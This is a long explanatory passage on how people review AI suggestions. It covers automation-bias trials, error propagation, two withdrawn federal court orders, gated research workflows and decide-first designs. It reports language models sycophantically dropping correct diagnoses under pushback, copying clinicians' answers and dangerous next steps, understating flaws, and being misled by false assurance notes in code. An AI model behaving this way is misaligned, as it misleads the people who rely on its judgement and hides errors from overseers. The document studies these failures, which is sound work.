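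| Correct answers | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, first-choice diagnosis | not tested | 90.5% | 76.1% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced | not tested | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced | not tested | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, no payments | 27.5% | not tested | 9.2% |

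How often the advice was wrong may explain the differences. People should become more careful if a tool keeps failing, but only if they notice. The share of wrong suggestions ranged from 30% of the mammograms after the first ten to nearly all of the film questions, and people still relied on the tool that was wrong most often. Most participants never learned which suggestions were wrong. None of these trials varied the error rate while keeping everything else the same, so its effect remains largely unknown.

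How often people caught mistakes also depended on what they stood to gain or lose. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of every answer.

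However, the incentives and feedback improved unaided performance too. On the one puzzle each person did without the assistant, accuracy was 42.4% in the control group and 64.2% in the motivated group. With wrong advice, it was 30.7% and 45.5%. The motivated group therefore caught more errors, but wrong advice did it no less damage, lowering its accuracy by about 19 points compared with about 12 in the control group.

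The payments in the film experiments had a smaller effect. When the advice on the screen was wrong, they raised correct answers from 7% to 14%, still only about half the unaided rate. Beck and colleagues found that a small bonus made no meaningful difference. The feedback may have helped Shaw and Nave's participants more than the money did, but their design can't separate the two. A few cents is a poor substitute for responsibility for a patient, and researchers can't ethically plant dangerous errors in real care to measure the effect of that responsibility.

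The evidence that expertise helps is more direct, because readers with different levels of experience faced the same kind of errors in the mammography experiment. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as suspicious, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each group made only 30 such readings in each condition, so the last result does not prove that very experienced readers are unaffected by the AI's errors.

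Experts were unaffected in one experiment and often misled in the other, perhaps because some suggestions are harder to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan and decide whether it is an aneurysm, but a BI-RADS rating sums up the whole image, so checking it means rating the image again. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for the mixed results of other trials. AI has improved cancer screening in large trials, but in another trial it did not measurably improve physicians' written diagnoses, even though the model working alone scored far higher than the physicians did. If checking a diagnosis takes as much reasoning as making one, physicians can't easily tell when to accept the model's.

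Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites research in which people deferred more as the output became harder to check. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most swapped digits but few errors that required them to apply a definition. But anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in seconds. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10, and the total is $1.20 instead of the stated $1.10. People still followed most of the wrong answers they got to puzzles of this type, so an easy check helps only if something prompts a person to make it.

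### From a trial to an office

An organisation shouldn't use a catch rate from one of these trials to predict how many errors its own reviewers will miss, because the trials contain far more errors than most workflows do.

Researchers plant errors in a third or half of the cases so that a much smaller study can give a usable estimate of the catch rate. With no planted errors, a model that is wrong on 2% of cases makes only about ten errors in 500. If reviewers catch five of them, the observed catch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%.

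How often mistakes appear may also change how people read. A reviewer who keeps finding mistakes has a reason to keep looking, but one who has accepted 200 correct labels in a row may stop. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a related concern that a reading list with an unusually high proportion of cancers may subconsciously shift a radiologist's threshold for flagging an image. If so, catch rates would be lower in practice, where mistakes are rarer, than in trials. But professionals may also take more care with real patients than with test cases, which would raise catch rates in practice. The trials don't show which effect is larger.

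Planted errors may also differ in kind from those that arise naturally, which are more varied. Qazi and colleagues inserted clinically significant mistakes, and Shaw and Nave chose the most tempting wrong answer to each puzzle. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented details, in 6.5% of a model's responses. They often described them as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. The researchers found that cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of its hallucinations, but a count of reported errors leaves out any that the reviewers overlooked. Planting errors avoids this problem because researchers know which errors there are to catch.

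Even an accurate catch rate would be only half of what the organisation needs:

*errors that get through = cases × model's error rate × (1 − catch rate)*

Records can become more accurate even when reviewers catch a smaller share of a model's mistakes. Suppose a model mislabels 30% of 1,000 complaints and reviewers catch half of those mistakes, so 150 errors reach the records. If a better model mislabels 2% and the reviewers, now less alert, catch only a fifth of the mistakes, 16 errors reach the records.

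In the puzzle experiment, half of the assistant's answers were wrong and people followed most of the wrong ones they saw, yet those with access to it averaged about 51% correct, compared with 45.8% for those without. If people relied on the assistant to the same extent whatever its quality, it would raise average accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 64% of the time. That threshold is specific to these puzzles, which people found hard and often got wrong in the same way as the assistant. When people do well unaided, as experienced staff usually do with routine complaints, wrong advice can change more correct answers and right advice can fix fewer mistakes.

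## How does an uncaught mistake spread through later work?

An error that a reviewer misses usually ends up in a file that other people use. The harm it does depends on how many of them rely on the file and whether any of them can still tell that a model suggested the entry.

### From a suggestion to a fact

In the complaint about somebody else's tablets, the model suggests "Institutional processes". "Safety" may have been a close second, but the screen shows only one category, so the reviewer can't tell that the choice was close. The reviewer clicks "accept", and the software stores the same click whether they read the whole complaint or only its first line. The record then shows the category, the date and the reviewer's name. The form has a field for who labelled the complaint but none for who suggested the label, so from then on the label looks like a human judgement.

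At the end of the month a manager counts the labels. The count leaves out what patients wrote, so even an attentive manager can't notice the mistake. A year later the office gives a new model 500 old complaints as worked examples, including this mislabelled one, and the new model suggests "Institutional processes" for the next medication mix-up. A reviewer who doubts this might look up how the office handled similar cases, and would find a precedent with a colleague's name on it. The new suggestion, the old record and the colleague's decision all come from one wrong suggestion, even though they seem to support one another.

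Omission errors are harder to trace because they leave no entry to question. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on safety engineering, Siddique (2026) argues that people who review an AI-written list of hazards mostly check the items on it. Checking a list has an end and shows progress, while searching for missing hazards does not. Siddique's model assumes that checking takes 60% to 70% of reviewers' effort, but this figure was not measured.

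Later quality checks can miss the same gaps. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared workflows for choosing studies for a literature review. A late run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 records that all four original workflows had passed over. Recall is measured only against relevant records that are already known, so a record that every workflow misses doesn't lower any workflow's recall.

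Not every mistake spreads. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a ten-stage AI system for reviewing medical evidence. If each stage were 95% accurate and errors were independent, only about 60% of the work (0.95¹⁰) would come through all ten stages without an error. *meta-pipe* says this calculation substantially overstates how much error builds up, because people correct some errors along the way, many errors don't cause others, and the statistical stages run ordinary code.

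*CoCoReviewBench* (2026) measured how early mistakes affect later work in a process that sorts comments from scientific peer reviews and then decides who was right when reviewer and author disagreed. The second step had an error rate of 31% when the sorting was correct and 47% when it was flawed. Some of that gap may come from comments that are difficult at both steps, and the paper concludes that propagation was not the main source of its errors.

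### What does a second reviewer add?

Suppose a model labels 1,000 complaints and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the 100 errors leaves 40. A second reviewer who catches 60% of those leaves 16, but one who catches only 20% leaves 32. After the first review, it would take four reviewers, each catching 20% of the remaining errors, to get down to about 16.

The second reviewer reads the same number of labels at either catch rate. If the first reviewer changed only wrong labels, 940 of the model's labels remain. Reading them all, the second reviewer finds one error per 39 labels at the higher catch rate and one per 118 at the lower.

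The second reviewer's catch rate is likely to be lower because the first reviewer has already removed the easy errors. The catch rates in the greenhouse-gas experiment were 82% for simple slips and 31% for definition errors. At those rates, a first reviewer checking work with 57 slips and 43 definition errors would catch 60% of the errors, leaving about 10 slips and 30 definition errors. An equally skilled second reviewer who didn't know the first one's decisions would catch about 18 of these 40, or 44%. Of the 22 errors still left, 20 would be definition errors. If the second reviewer can also see that a colleague has approved the label, they have another reason to let it pass, and their catch rate could fall towards 20%.

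Overlap between reviewers also makes the remaining errors hard to count. Suppose two people each check all 1,000 labels and each catch 60 of the 100 errors. If their misses are independent, about 36 of the errors they catch will be the same ones, and an auditor can estimate the total:

*estimated errors = first reviewer's catches × second reviewer's catches / catches in common*

This gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, the correct total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. But if the second reviewer finds only 8 errors that the first one missed, both have caught the same 52, and the estimate falls to 69. The two have found 68 errors between them, so the auditor would conclude that one is left, when there are actually 32.

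### Two court orders

In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out false statements in them. That October, Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) confirmed in letters to the federal courts' administrative office that their staff had used AI tools, and explained how the text had reached the public record.

Judge Neals was hearing a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. A law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, although the judge's staff had an unwritten rule against using it. On 30 June, an early draft went onto the court's public docket as the judge's opinion. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the company's lawyer found that the opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and included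 quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. The opinion also attributed two statements to the defendants that nobody had accused them of making.

Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July, but lawyers suing a different biopharma company had already cited it to support their own claim. Lawyers ordinarily have good reason to assume that a published opinion has been checked, and these lawyers agreed to withdraw the citation only after their opponents pointed out some of the errors.

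Wingate's 20 July order temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to gather public information about the case. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and mentioned four people who do not appear in it. Wingate replaced the order three days later.

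Both judges normally put drafts through several levels of review, including a citation check, before docketing them, but both wrote that these drafts had not gone through that process. The two cases therefore provide little evidence about how well legal reviewers catch a model's mistakes. The failure was that nothing stopped an unreviewed draft from becoming a public order.

The judges mostly changed the steps before docketing. Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft, and staff must print each cited case and attach it to the final version. Neals put the ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened the existing review. Neither letter describes anything that would prevent staff from docketing a draft without a completed review.

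Printing the cases should expose an invented one, since there would be nothing to print. It wouldn't necessarily have exposed the errors in the CorMedix opinion, because at least two of the three misreported cases existed as cited, and somebody would have had to read them to find that they had the opposite outcome. A written ban is clearer than a spoken one, but an intern who ignored the spoken ban might ignore the written one too. If staff hide their use of AI, the next reader doesn't know to look for made-up quotations.

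The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) describes interim guidance under which staff should independently verify all AI output and consider disclosing their use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a survey of federal judges, found that one in three let their staff use AI and one in four had no official policy.

The corrections also lost information. Both judges removed the faulty text from public view so that nobody would cite it, which was a reasonable aim. But the New Jersey docket entry recorded only that the opinion had been "entered in error", and Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical". Someone who had already saved or cited either document could not tell from those explanations what was wrong with it. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, asked both judges to restore the originals. Leaving the originals on the docket with every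 page marked "withdrawn" would have discouraged citation without hiding what had happened.

In New Jersey, the errors don't seem to have decided the result. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals's corrected opinion in August again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. In the Mississippi case, however, Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that in October 2026 an appeals court vacated Wingate's preliminary injunction against the law and ordered the case transferred to another judge.

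### A workflow that can refuse to publish

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a workflow in which nobody can skip the review. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out studies in economics and social science, from the research question to the draft paper, using four datasets. In one version, the model also wrote the code for the data and statistics, and each stage led automatically to the next. In the other, fixed code did the calculations, and the work stopped at three points until a researcher approved the question, then the method (before seeing the final estimates), and finally publication.

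Each version ran 100 times, and three experts graded the results. Critical failures occurred in 72 of the runs without gates and 16 of the runs with gates and fixed code. These failures included questions the data couldn't answer, invalid methods and invented references. Fabricated references or facts were the main problem in 21 of the ungated runs and 3 of the gated ones.

The two versions differed in both the gates and the code, so the fall from 72 to 16 is not the effect of human review alone. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies on two of the datasets, with 20 runs for each combination of gates and code. The table shows the share that failed.

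| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 failed without them. The approximate 95% confidence interval for this 20-point difference runs from −1 to 41 percentage points, so chance could explain it. Fixed code lowered the failure rate by 30 points, with an interval from about 9 to 51. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence for moving calculations from the model to fixed code than for adding human approval, although both probably help.

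The scoring also favoured the gates. A gated run counted as a success if a researcher refused to publish the study because of a flaw, but the ungated version had no way to stop. The experts judged the method not credible in 35 of the 100 gated runs, yet only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 runs with a weak method were therefore not counted as failures, presumably because someone had stopped them. This scoring makes sense if the aim is to keep bad studies from readers, but a researcher who found a flaw in every study and refused to publish any would have had no failures. The graders weren't supposed to know which version they were looking at, but a record ending in a human refusal would have shown them.

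In one run, the model proposed comparing rural and urban residents to see whether a Chinese health insurance scheme had reduced inflammation. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the scheme, but a standard test showed that their trends had already differed before it began. Early drafts reported the problem but understated its severity. Later rounds of review treated it as serious, and the researcher at the last gate refused to approve the study. Without that refusal, readers might have seen only the understated warning.

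Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long the researchers at the gates took over each decision, what they looked at, or whether others would have decided differently. The results therefore can't show whether the gates would still work for someone with forty approvals to get through in a morning. *meta-pipe* makes a more cautious claim about its own five gates, describing them as a way to build trust and leaving open whether they improve accuracy.

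### Errors that people learn

A model's mistakes can also affect cases where it made no suggestion, if people start making the same mistakes themselves. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this with image classifiers and simple algorithms, not language models. In the main experiment, 50 people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

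The researchers then trained a classifier on those answers, and its output was "more sad" about 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", its output was "more sad" every time, because always giving the more common label is right 53% of the time and no other rule can be expected to do better. When they used correct labels and switched just enough to create the same small bias, the classifier's bias stayed at 3 percentage points. If an office trains a model on hurried labels, the model could exaggerate their bias in a similar way.

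Next, 50 new people judged faces for 300 rounds. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could then change theirs. Before they had seen any of the classifier's answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the rounds, they chose it in 56.3% of their initial answers, rising from 50.7% in the first 50 rounds to 61.4% in the last 50. They gave these initial answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that set of faces, so they were not copying it but had become more biased themselves.

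People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift, but those answers (55% "more sad") were less biased than the classifier's, so there was also less bias to absorb. The description of the partner mattered too. When Glickman and Sharot presented the classifier as a person, participants' share of "more sad" answers rose only to 55.3% by the last block, and when they presented human answers as an AI's, it rose to 54.6%.

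The same process can improve people's judgement. In another task, 120 people estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Both algorithms influenced participants equally relative to their starting point, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

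These were quick perceptual judgements, and Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the bias lasts. The main experiment also ran the loop only once, from people to a classifier and back to people. The finding is still a problem for anyone who relies on a second reader, because a reviewer who has used a model for months may repeat its mistakes even on complaints that arrive without a suggestion, and the record would correctly show that no model was involved.

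### Containing an error

A provenance label shows where a piece of data came from and who has checked it. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a climate review compiled with AI help, links each piece of evidence to the original paper, the model run that extracted it and the person who validated it. When the team corrected an error, they recorded the mistake, the correction and the evidence for the correction. The most consequential unnoticed error in the project came from a human process, so a record of only the AI's contributions would not have been enough.

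In the complaints office, a useful label would include the model version that suggested the category, whether the reviewer changed the suggestion and whether they had opened the full complaint. If the office later found that this version misfiled medication mix-ups, it could recheck the suggestions that reviewers had accepted from that version, then correct the monthly totals and the examples it had given to the new model. If it had recorded only the reviewers' names, it would have to recheck every label.

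Provenance labels seem to help more with tracing errors than with catching them. The New York annotators accepted the model's tags just as readily when the tags were labelled as AI-generated. A "checked" label could even lead to fewer errors being caught if the next reader takes it as a reason not to look.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found this problem when the next reader is a language model. They gave models computer code with notes from an analysis program and asked them to look for security flaws. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safeguard was present. Compared with true notes about the same operations, these false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a safeguard as missing never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the safeguard and found it. A reviewer's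 approval is also an assurance, so a later model may give it less scrutiny than a warning, though Liu and Gao did not test notes from human reviewers.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help, and the most promising instruction failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, and then showing the model which notes were false, worked better. When false assurances were present, this method raised one model's accuracy by 12 points. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant.

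It is therefore better to make checking the source a separate task than to ask for care in general. Software can do part of this task. A text search would have shown that the quotations in the CorMedix opinion weren't in the decisions it cited, but a person or another model would still have had to read those decisions to see who won. Checking the source can't help when the source is wrong or when the mistake is an omission.

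Gates make work wait for a person, so they make most sense before steps that are hard to undo. A wrong label on a draft is easy to fix, but it is much harder to take back a court order that other lawyers have cited or to remove a mistake from a model trained on it. A gate also has to stop the work unless someone actively approves it. The courts had reviews, but a draft could reach the docket without them. In the workflow that Zhu and colleagues built, a study could not proceed until a researcher had decided.

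At the complaints office, closing a complaint is hard to undo because staff may never look at it again. Before closing one, the office could require someone to read the patient's own words, without seeing the category, and answer whether anyone might have received the wrong medicine. In the tablets case, the answer matters to two patients, because someone else may have gone home without their tablets.

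## Does it help to have the person decide first?

A reviewer who records a category for the tablets complaint before the screen shows "Institutional processes" can't be anchored by that label while reading. Deciding first also leaves a record of the reviewer's unaided judgement, which is normally missing from the advisor arrangement. But the reviewer still sees the model's label before making the final decision, so only the first answer is independent. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether deciding first improves the final answer.

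### Making people think before they accept

Having the person decide first is one form of cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine. Many diagnostic errors happen because a doctor settles too quickly on a familiar answer rather than from a lack of knowledge. Some hospitals therefore use checklists, have doctors pause before committing to a diagnosis, or ask them to explicitly rule out an alternative.

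Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea to AI advice. They argue that people usually follow or ignore an AI system based on a general impression of how good it is, because judging each suggestion on its merits takes effort. Adding an explanation may not help, since people can treat the mere presence of one as a sign of competence. A forcing step is supposed to make them think about each case.

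In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The researchers used a simulated AI, not a language model, and made it misidentify the main ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Two ordinary designs immediately showed the AI's suggestion with an explanation. One of the three forcing designs asked people to decide first and then let them revise, another showed the suggestion only on request, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

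| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, forcing lowered the share of people who chose it from 64% to 48%. Forcing also more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without AI still did much better on those questions.

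Forcing did not improve accuracy overall, possibly because people did worse with it when the AI was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. On those questions, the averages in the table imply that people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once, and about 67% of the time with forcing. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This threshold is only an illustration, because the five-point gap could be due to chance, but sceptical reviewers face the same trade-off between catching errors and accepting correct answers when a model is mostly right.

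The experiment is weaker evidence for having the person decide first than for forcing designs in general, because the table pools the results of all three forcing designs. The three designs did not differ significantly, but each person tried only two designs, so the comparison is imprecise. A short delay may work as well as an initial decision.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted an interface more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. They describe this as a trade-off between protection and popularity. However, the forcing designs scored only slightly lower on willingness to use the system often, averaging 3.6 on a five-point scale compared with 3.8 for the ordinary designs, and the difference was not significant.

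A second concern is that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. This was true on the strictest measure, which required choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised these people's success rate from 2% to 11%, and everyone else's from 3% to 6%. But the two groups gained similar amounts (21 and 17 points) on choosing the right ingredient alone.

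### Predicting who will be rearrested

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) compared showing people an algorithm's estimate before and after they made their own prediction. They recruited people without legal expertise to read short descriptions of offenders in Pennsylvania and predict whether each would be rearrested within three years, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. A statistical program also estimated the risk from details such as age, current charge and criminal record. Some participants saw its estimate alongside the description, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the estimate.

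The people who decided first gave final probabilities significantly closer to the program's than those who saw its estimate from the start. If anchoring were the main problem, the reverse should have happened. The two groups' predictive performance was nearly identical. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which reanalyses the experiment, notes that the groups also did not clearly differ in how often they wrongly predicted a rearrest or wrongly ruled one out.

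A possible explanation is that a request to revise draws attention to the gap between the person's estimate and the program's, and moving towards the program's is an easy way to respond. Someone who sees the program's estimate alongside the offender's age and record may instead treat the estimate as one more fact. The experiment can't confirm this. It is also weak evidence about careful professionals, because participants spent a median of only ten seconds on each offender.

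An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had people predict the behaviour of criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of a statistical model. According to Fogliato and colleagues, participants who recorded their own answer first made better predictions. But under every design Green and Chen tried, people could not judge their own accuracy or the model's, and did not rely on the model more when it performed better. Recording an answer first lets a reviewer notice a disagreement with the model, but it does not show them which answer is right.

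### Seventy clinicians and a synthesis

None of those systems was a language model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders using a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. The 70 clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients.

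In the model-first group, 27 clinicians saw the model's likely diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own answers. In the human-first group, 43 clinicians first answered using ordinary resources such as medical databases and web searches. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. The system could also write a synthesis listing where the clinician and the model agreed or disagreed, with points for and against each diagnosis. The human-first group saw this synthesis straight after the model's analysis, while it was optional for the model-first group.

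Without knowing which group each answer came from, two physicians graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The average score was 85% for the model-first group, 82% for the human-first group and 75% for the group with ordinary resources. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

The estimated advantage of model-first order was 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from model-first order or a small one from human-first order.

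The difference was larger for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most directly affect a patient's care, where the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This result is less reliable than the main one because the main analysis adjusted for each clinician answering several cases, while the paper describes only a simple t-test for separate sections.

The 75% baseline came from the human-first clinicians' own initial answers, not from a separate group, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again rather than from the model's advice. After they consulted the model, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in about 36% of cases and fell in about 8%.

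Model-first order may have done slightly better because the model was better than the clinicians. Giving a better model more influence tends to raise scores. The trial doesn't show which order would protect clinicians from a wrong suggestion because, unlike the trials that measured catch rates, it didn't include deliberately planted errors.

The researchers also did not measure whether either order made clinicians' judgements more alike, which would have required comparing different clinicians' answers to the same case. The model made scores more alike by raising the lowest ones, but two clinicians can earn the same score with different diagnoses.

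### The model can anchor on the person

The human-first clinicians also received a less independent second opinion than the researchers had intended. They pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the person who ran the sessions noticed that its supposedly independent diagnoses often resembled the clinician's.

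Everett and colleagues then examined a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group, and counted how many of a human-first clinician's three initial diagnoses appeared in the model's analysis. All three appeared in 48% of cases in the human-first group, where the model was given the clinician's answers, and in 3% in the model-first group, where it was given only the case. The suggested next steps overlapped completely in 52% of the human-first sample and 24% of the model-first sample.

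This analysis was unplanned and used only two of the six cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the difference is large and easy to explain. A language model generates its answer from everything in its input, and telling it to disregard some of the text doesn't remove that text. Training may add to the problem, because developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers more highly.

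The researchers had told the model to list five diagnoses. If three repeat the clinician's, only two can be new. The clinician may also take the repeated ones as independent confirmation, even though the model partly copied them. Chappidi and colleagues raise the same concern about false confirmation in their review. They found that some second-opinion systems tell the model what the person thinks and others don't, and they warn that telling the model can slant its output.

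The copying also makes the two orders harder to compare, because the trial can't separate two possible reasons why human-first clinicians did worse on the final diagnosis. They may have committed to an answer too early, or their model may have had less to add.

### Sixty-one cases and a missing diagnosis

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem more systematically, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most variants differed only in how much reasoning the model did before it answered.

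Each variant analysed every case 20 times under each of three conditions. In the first, it received only the case. In the second, it also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses and sensible next steps, with the correct diagnosis on the list. In the third, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with plausible mistakes. In all three, the researchers instructed the variant to analyse the case independently.

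With the expert's input, the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and it rose significantly for all 21 variants. With the misleading input it fell by an average of 5.4 points, and the fall was significant for 14 of them. The differences between models were large:

| Effect of the misleading input on including the correct diagnosis | Percentage points |
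|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | −10.4 |
| Average of all 21 variants | −5.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 |

The gain from sharing the clinician's view with the model is nearly four times the loss, but this ratio overstates the benefit. The gain came when the expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis, so the clinician learns little when the model repeats it. The loss occurs when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, which is when a second opinion matters most. GPT-5 without reasoning, for instance, included the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of its answers when it had only the case, but in 65.1% after receiving a list that lacked it.

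The expert's input did help in one way that copying a list can't fully explain, by making all 21 variants more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first. This could help a clinician who has the right answer among several and can't choose. A designer can still get this benefit by sharing the clinician's list after the model's unaided answer is on record.

Models also copied dangerous advice. Physicians had rated each mistaken next step by the harm it could cause. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 attempts, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

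Lopez and colleagues tried several instructions as a remedy. The most consistent was a statement that the clinician was not confident in their own reasoning. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, adding it restored the correct diagnoses lost to misleading input, without reducing the gains from expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most harmful steps.

Discussing a disagreement with the model may not settle who is right either. In another test, the researchers had each model choose a final diagnosis, then argued against it. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis every time they argued for it, but it also abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when they argued for a plausible wrong one. Its agreement was therefore almost no evidence that the researchers' argument was right. The GPT-5 variants that reasoned before answering gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to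 7% of the time, but they accepted a valid correction only 26% to 28% of the time.

The researchers wrote these arguments and most of the clinical input themselves, and real clinicians' notes are usually messier. But they also tested GPT-4o with real answers from the trial by Everett and colleagues. The share of its analyses that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% without those answers to 79.4% with them.

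Newer models have replaced the ones in the study and may copy a person's answer less often. Since the models in the study varied so much, an organisation would need to test its own. It could run past cases twice, once with a colleague's answer in the input and once without, and count how often the model's answer changes.

### Keeping both answers independent

To keep the two judgements independent, the person should answer before seeing the model's answer, and the model should answer without the person's answer in its input. Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow for models that conform easily, so that the model answers before it receives the clinician's reasoning. The clinician can still decide first under this workflow if the model's answer stays hidden until they have done so.

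For the complaints office, this leads to a simple procedure:

1. The software sends the complaint to the model in a new session, without any reviewer's label, comments or earlier conversation. It stores the suggested category where the reviewer can't see it.
2. The reviewer reads the complaint and records a category.
3. The software locks both answers and only then displays them together.
4. The reviewer makes a final decision, which the software stores as a third entry without overwriting the first two.

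A separate session is more dependable than an instruction to ignore the reviewer's answer, because a model can't copy text it never received. It is also easy to arrange, since the model can process the complaints overnight. Categories are easy to compare, but free-text diagnoses are harder because two phrases can mean the same thing, and a model may have to match them. Lopez and colleagues warn that combining human and model reasoning always carries a risk of anchoring, which is a good reason to lock the original answers before anything combines them.

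The trial by Everett and colleagues did not test this procedure, because in each group only the first analysis, whether the clinician's or the model's, was independent. A third group in which both analyses were independent would show whether the human-first order does better when the model does not copy the clinician.

A model that doesn't see the person's view may miss something useful. Chappidi and colleagues cite evidence that human input can improve a model's answers on tasks that need refined judgement. To avoid this loss, the person should share facts but hold back conclusions. For example, a doctor should tell the model that the patient looks pale, but not yet that anaemia seems likely. If the conclusions might help too, the software can run the model again with them and store that answer separately.

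The input can also contain someone's conclusion without anyone noticing. A receptionist might forward the tablets complaint with the comment "another one about waiting times", and the software might pass the whole email to the model. The reviewer would probably read the comment too, so both could choose the same wrong category without seeing each other's answer. Separate sessions can't remove this shared influence.

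### What happens after the reveal

After seeing the model's answer, a reviewer may move their final decision a long way towards it. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using PULSE, a medical language model that also searches the research literature, on 82 difficult cases of hormonal and related disorders. In serial use, five junior specialists made a diagnosis and then reviewed PULSE's. In concurrent use, three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in specialist training) had PULSE's output from the start.

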